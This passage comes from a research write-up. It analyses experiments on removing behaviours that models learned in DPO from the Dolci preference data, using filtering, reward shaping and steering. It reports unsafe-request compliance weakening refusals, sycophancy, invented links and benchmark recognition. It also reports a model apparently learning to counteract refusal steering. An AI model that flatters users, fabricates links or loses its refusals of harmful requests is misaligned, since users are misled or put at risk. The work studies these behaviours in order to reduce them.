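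The side effects may also come from the data. Answers with tables often have bold headings, so filtering out whole pairs with even a perfect detector of bold text would remove many tables. Selecting the pairs with the same text search used to measure the results would test this. If emojis and tables still fell as much, the overlap in Dolci would be the cause, and a better probe wouldn't help.

### Restoring refusals

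Reading Dolci suggested that some of its preference pairs reward compliance with unsafe requests. In tests by Bhalla and colleagues, all four models did refuse less after DPO. The researchers then tried to prevent this with filtering, reward shaping and steering. They also tried inoculation prompting but dropped it because it gave no consistent improvement.

A good intervention should raise refusals of harmful requests without raising refusals of harmless ones. Only reward shaping did this with some consistency across the four models, which range from 7 to 70 billion parameters. It also kept much of DPO's improvement in general ability. Increasing its strength raised refusals further but somewhat reduced general ability.

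This makes reward shaping the most useful of the three for a developer, but filtering is a better test of whether Dolci's pairs weakened the safeguards. Reward shaping can add a preference for refusals that was never in the labels, so it could make a model safer even if the suspected pairs had done no harm, while filtering can only remove what the model would have learned from the data. Filtering produced the desired pattern less consistently, so the unsafe pairs may explain only part of the change. The rest could come from pairs that reward answering harmless requests, or from unsafe pairs that the filter missed.

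Steering failed at first for a different reason. Bhalla and colleagues applied a refusal direction from the SFT model while training it on the chosen responses. After training, adding the same direction affected the model's refusals less than before. A direction recalculated from the trained model was also weaker than expected, but the shortfall was smaller. The researchers suspect the model had learned to counteract the steering because training on Dolci still rewarded the opposite behaviour.

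Steering towards refusal worked better when applied while the model processed the rejected responses, which is where DPO was teaching it to refuse less. Reward shaping avoids this problem because it changes the training objective without specifying how the model should adapt.

### Four behaviours that were harder to remove

In their last experiments, Bhalla and colleagues tested interventions on the four behaviours they had found in particular contexts: flattery in answers about physics, questionable fan fiction, recognition of benchmarks, and invented links on sensitive topics. For each, they report the intervention that worked best. The behaviours became less common on average, but only the fall in invented links was statistically significant.

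The three weak results are probably weaker than they appear, because choosing the best of several interventions inflates the results compared with a method fixed in advance. But a real, modest reduction can fall short of statistical significance, so these results are not evidence that the interventions had no effect.

Bhalla and colleagues also ran a broader set of sycophancy tests, on which Llama already scored high before DPO. Stronger reward shaping brought sycophancy back to roughly its level after SFT, but very strong shaping damaged general ability without reducing sycophancy further. They take this as a sign that Dolci contains too little sycophancy for the method to work with. Even with a sycophancy probe, they had found few clearly sycophantic pairs outside the physics group.

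A successful removal should return sycophancy to the SFT level, though, because it cancels what DPO added. The method failed only at the more ambitious task of removing sycophancy that the model had learned before DPO.

For contrast, Bhalla and colleagues used reward shaping to make a model more playful. Its playfulness rose steadily as the shaping got stronger, while its general ability fell. They take this as evidence that reward shaping works when the data represent a concept clearly. But promoting a trait may be easier than suppressing one, since the shaping term supplies its own reward. Suppressing playfulness, or promoting sycophancy, would be a fairer comparison.

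### What a failed removal means

If the model still learns the behaviour after a researcher tries to remove the concept from training, the simplest explanation is that the hypothesis was false. The chosen responses may show the concept more often without having taught it to the model, or the model may have learned the behaviour from something else. Before accepting this explanation, the researcher has to check that the intervention removed the concept's signal. The planted traits help with this check, because a method that can't remove overconfidence from pairs written to teach it is unlikely to remove it from ordinary data.

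The concept may also be entangled with others. "Flatters the user in answers about physics" combines a topic with a manner, and the model may not represent the combination separately. If so, even with the physics pairs removed, it could still learn flattery from pairs on other subjects and apply it to physics. One way to test this is to widen the filter in steps, first to flattery in all the sciences and then to flattery anywhere. If the behaviour disappears only with a wider filter, the original hypothesis was too narrow rather than false.

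In the fan fiction case, Bhalla and colleagues removed the questionable stories from the preference pairs with a text search, but DPO still tended to increase the behaviour. The model had probably already learned it from the larger group of such stories in the SFT data. They think other preference pairs probably rewarded fan fiction in general, which also strengthened the questionable kind.

The SFT data can explain why the behaviour was present before DPO, but not why it increased afterwards. Something in the remaining pairs must have strengthened it, such as fan fiction the search had missed, harmless fan fiction or a general preference for complying with requests. Filtering out all fan fiction would help distinguish between these causes. Removing the stories from the SFT data and repeating both stages would test how much the increase depends on what the model learned during SFT.

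Removal can also fail because no particular pairs carry the signal. This may be true of the sycophancy that Olmo 3 learned from Dolci, which Blank and colleagues attribute to the choice of models that wrote the responses. A filter for visible sycophancy would have removed little and probably would not have prevented the behavior, even though the preference data were responsible. Replacing one of the models that wrote the responses is then a better test than searching for pairs to delete.
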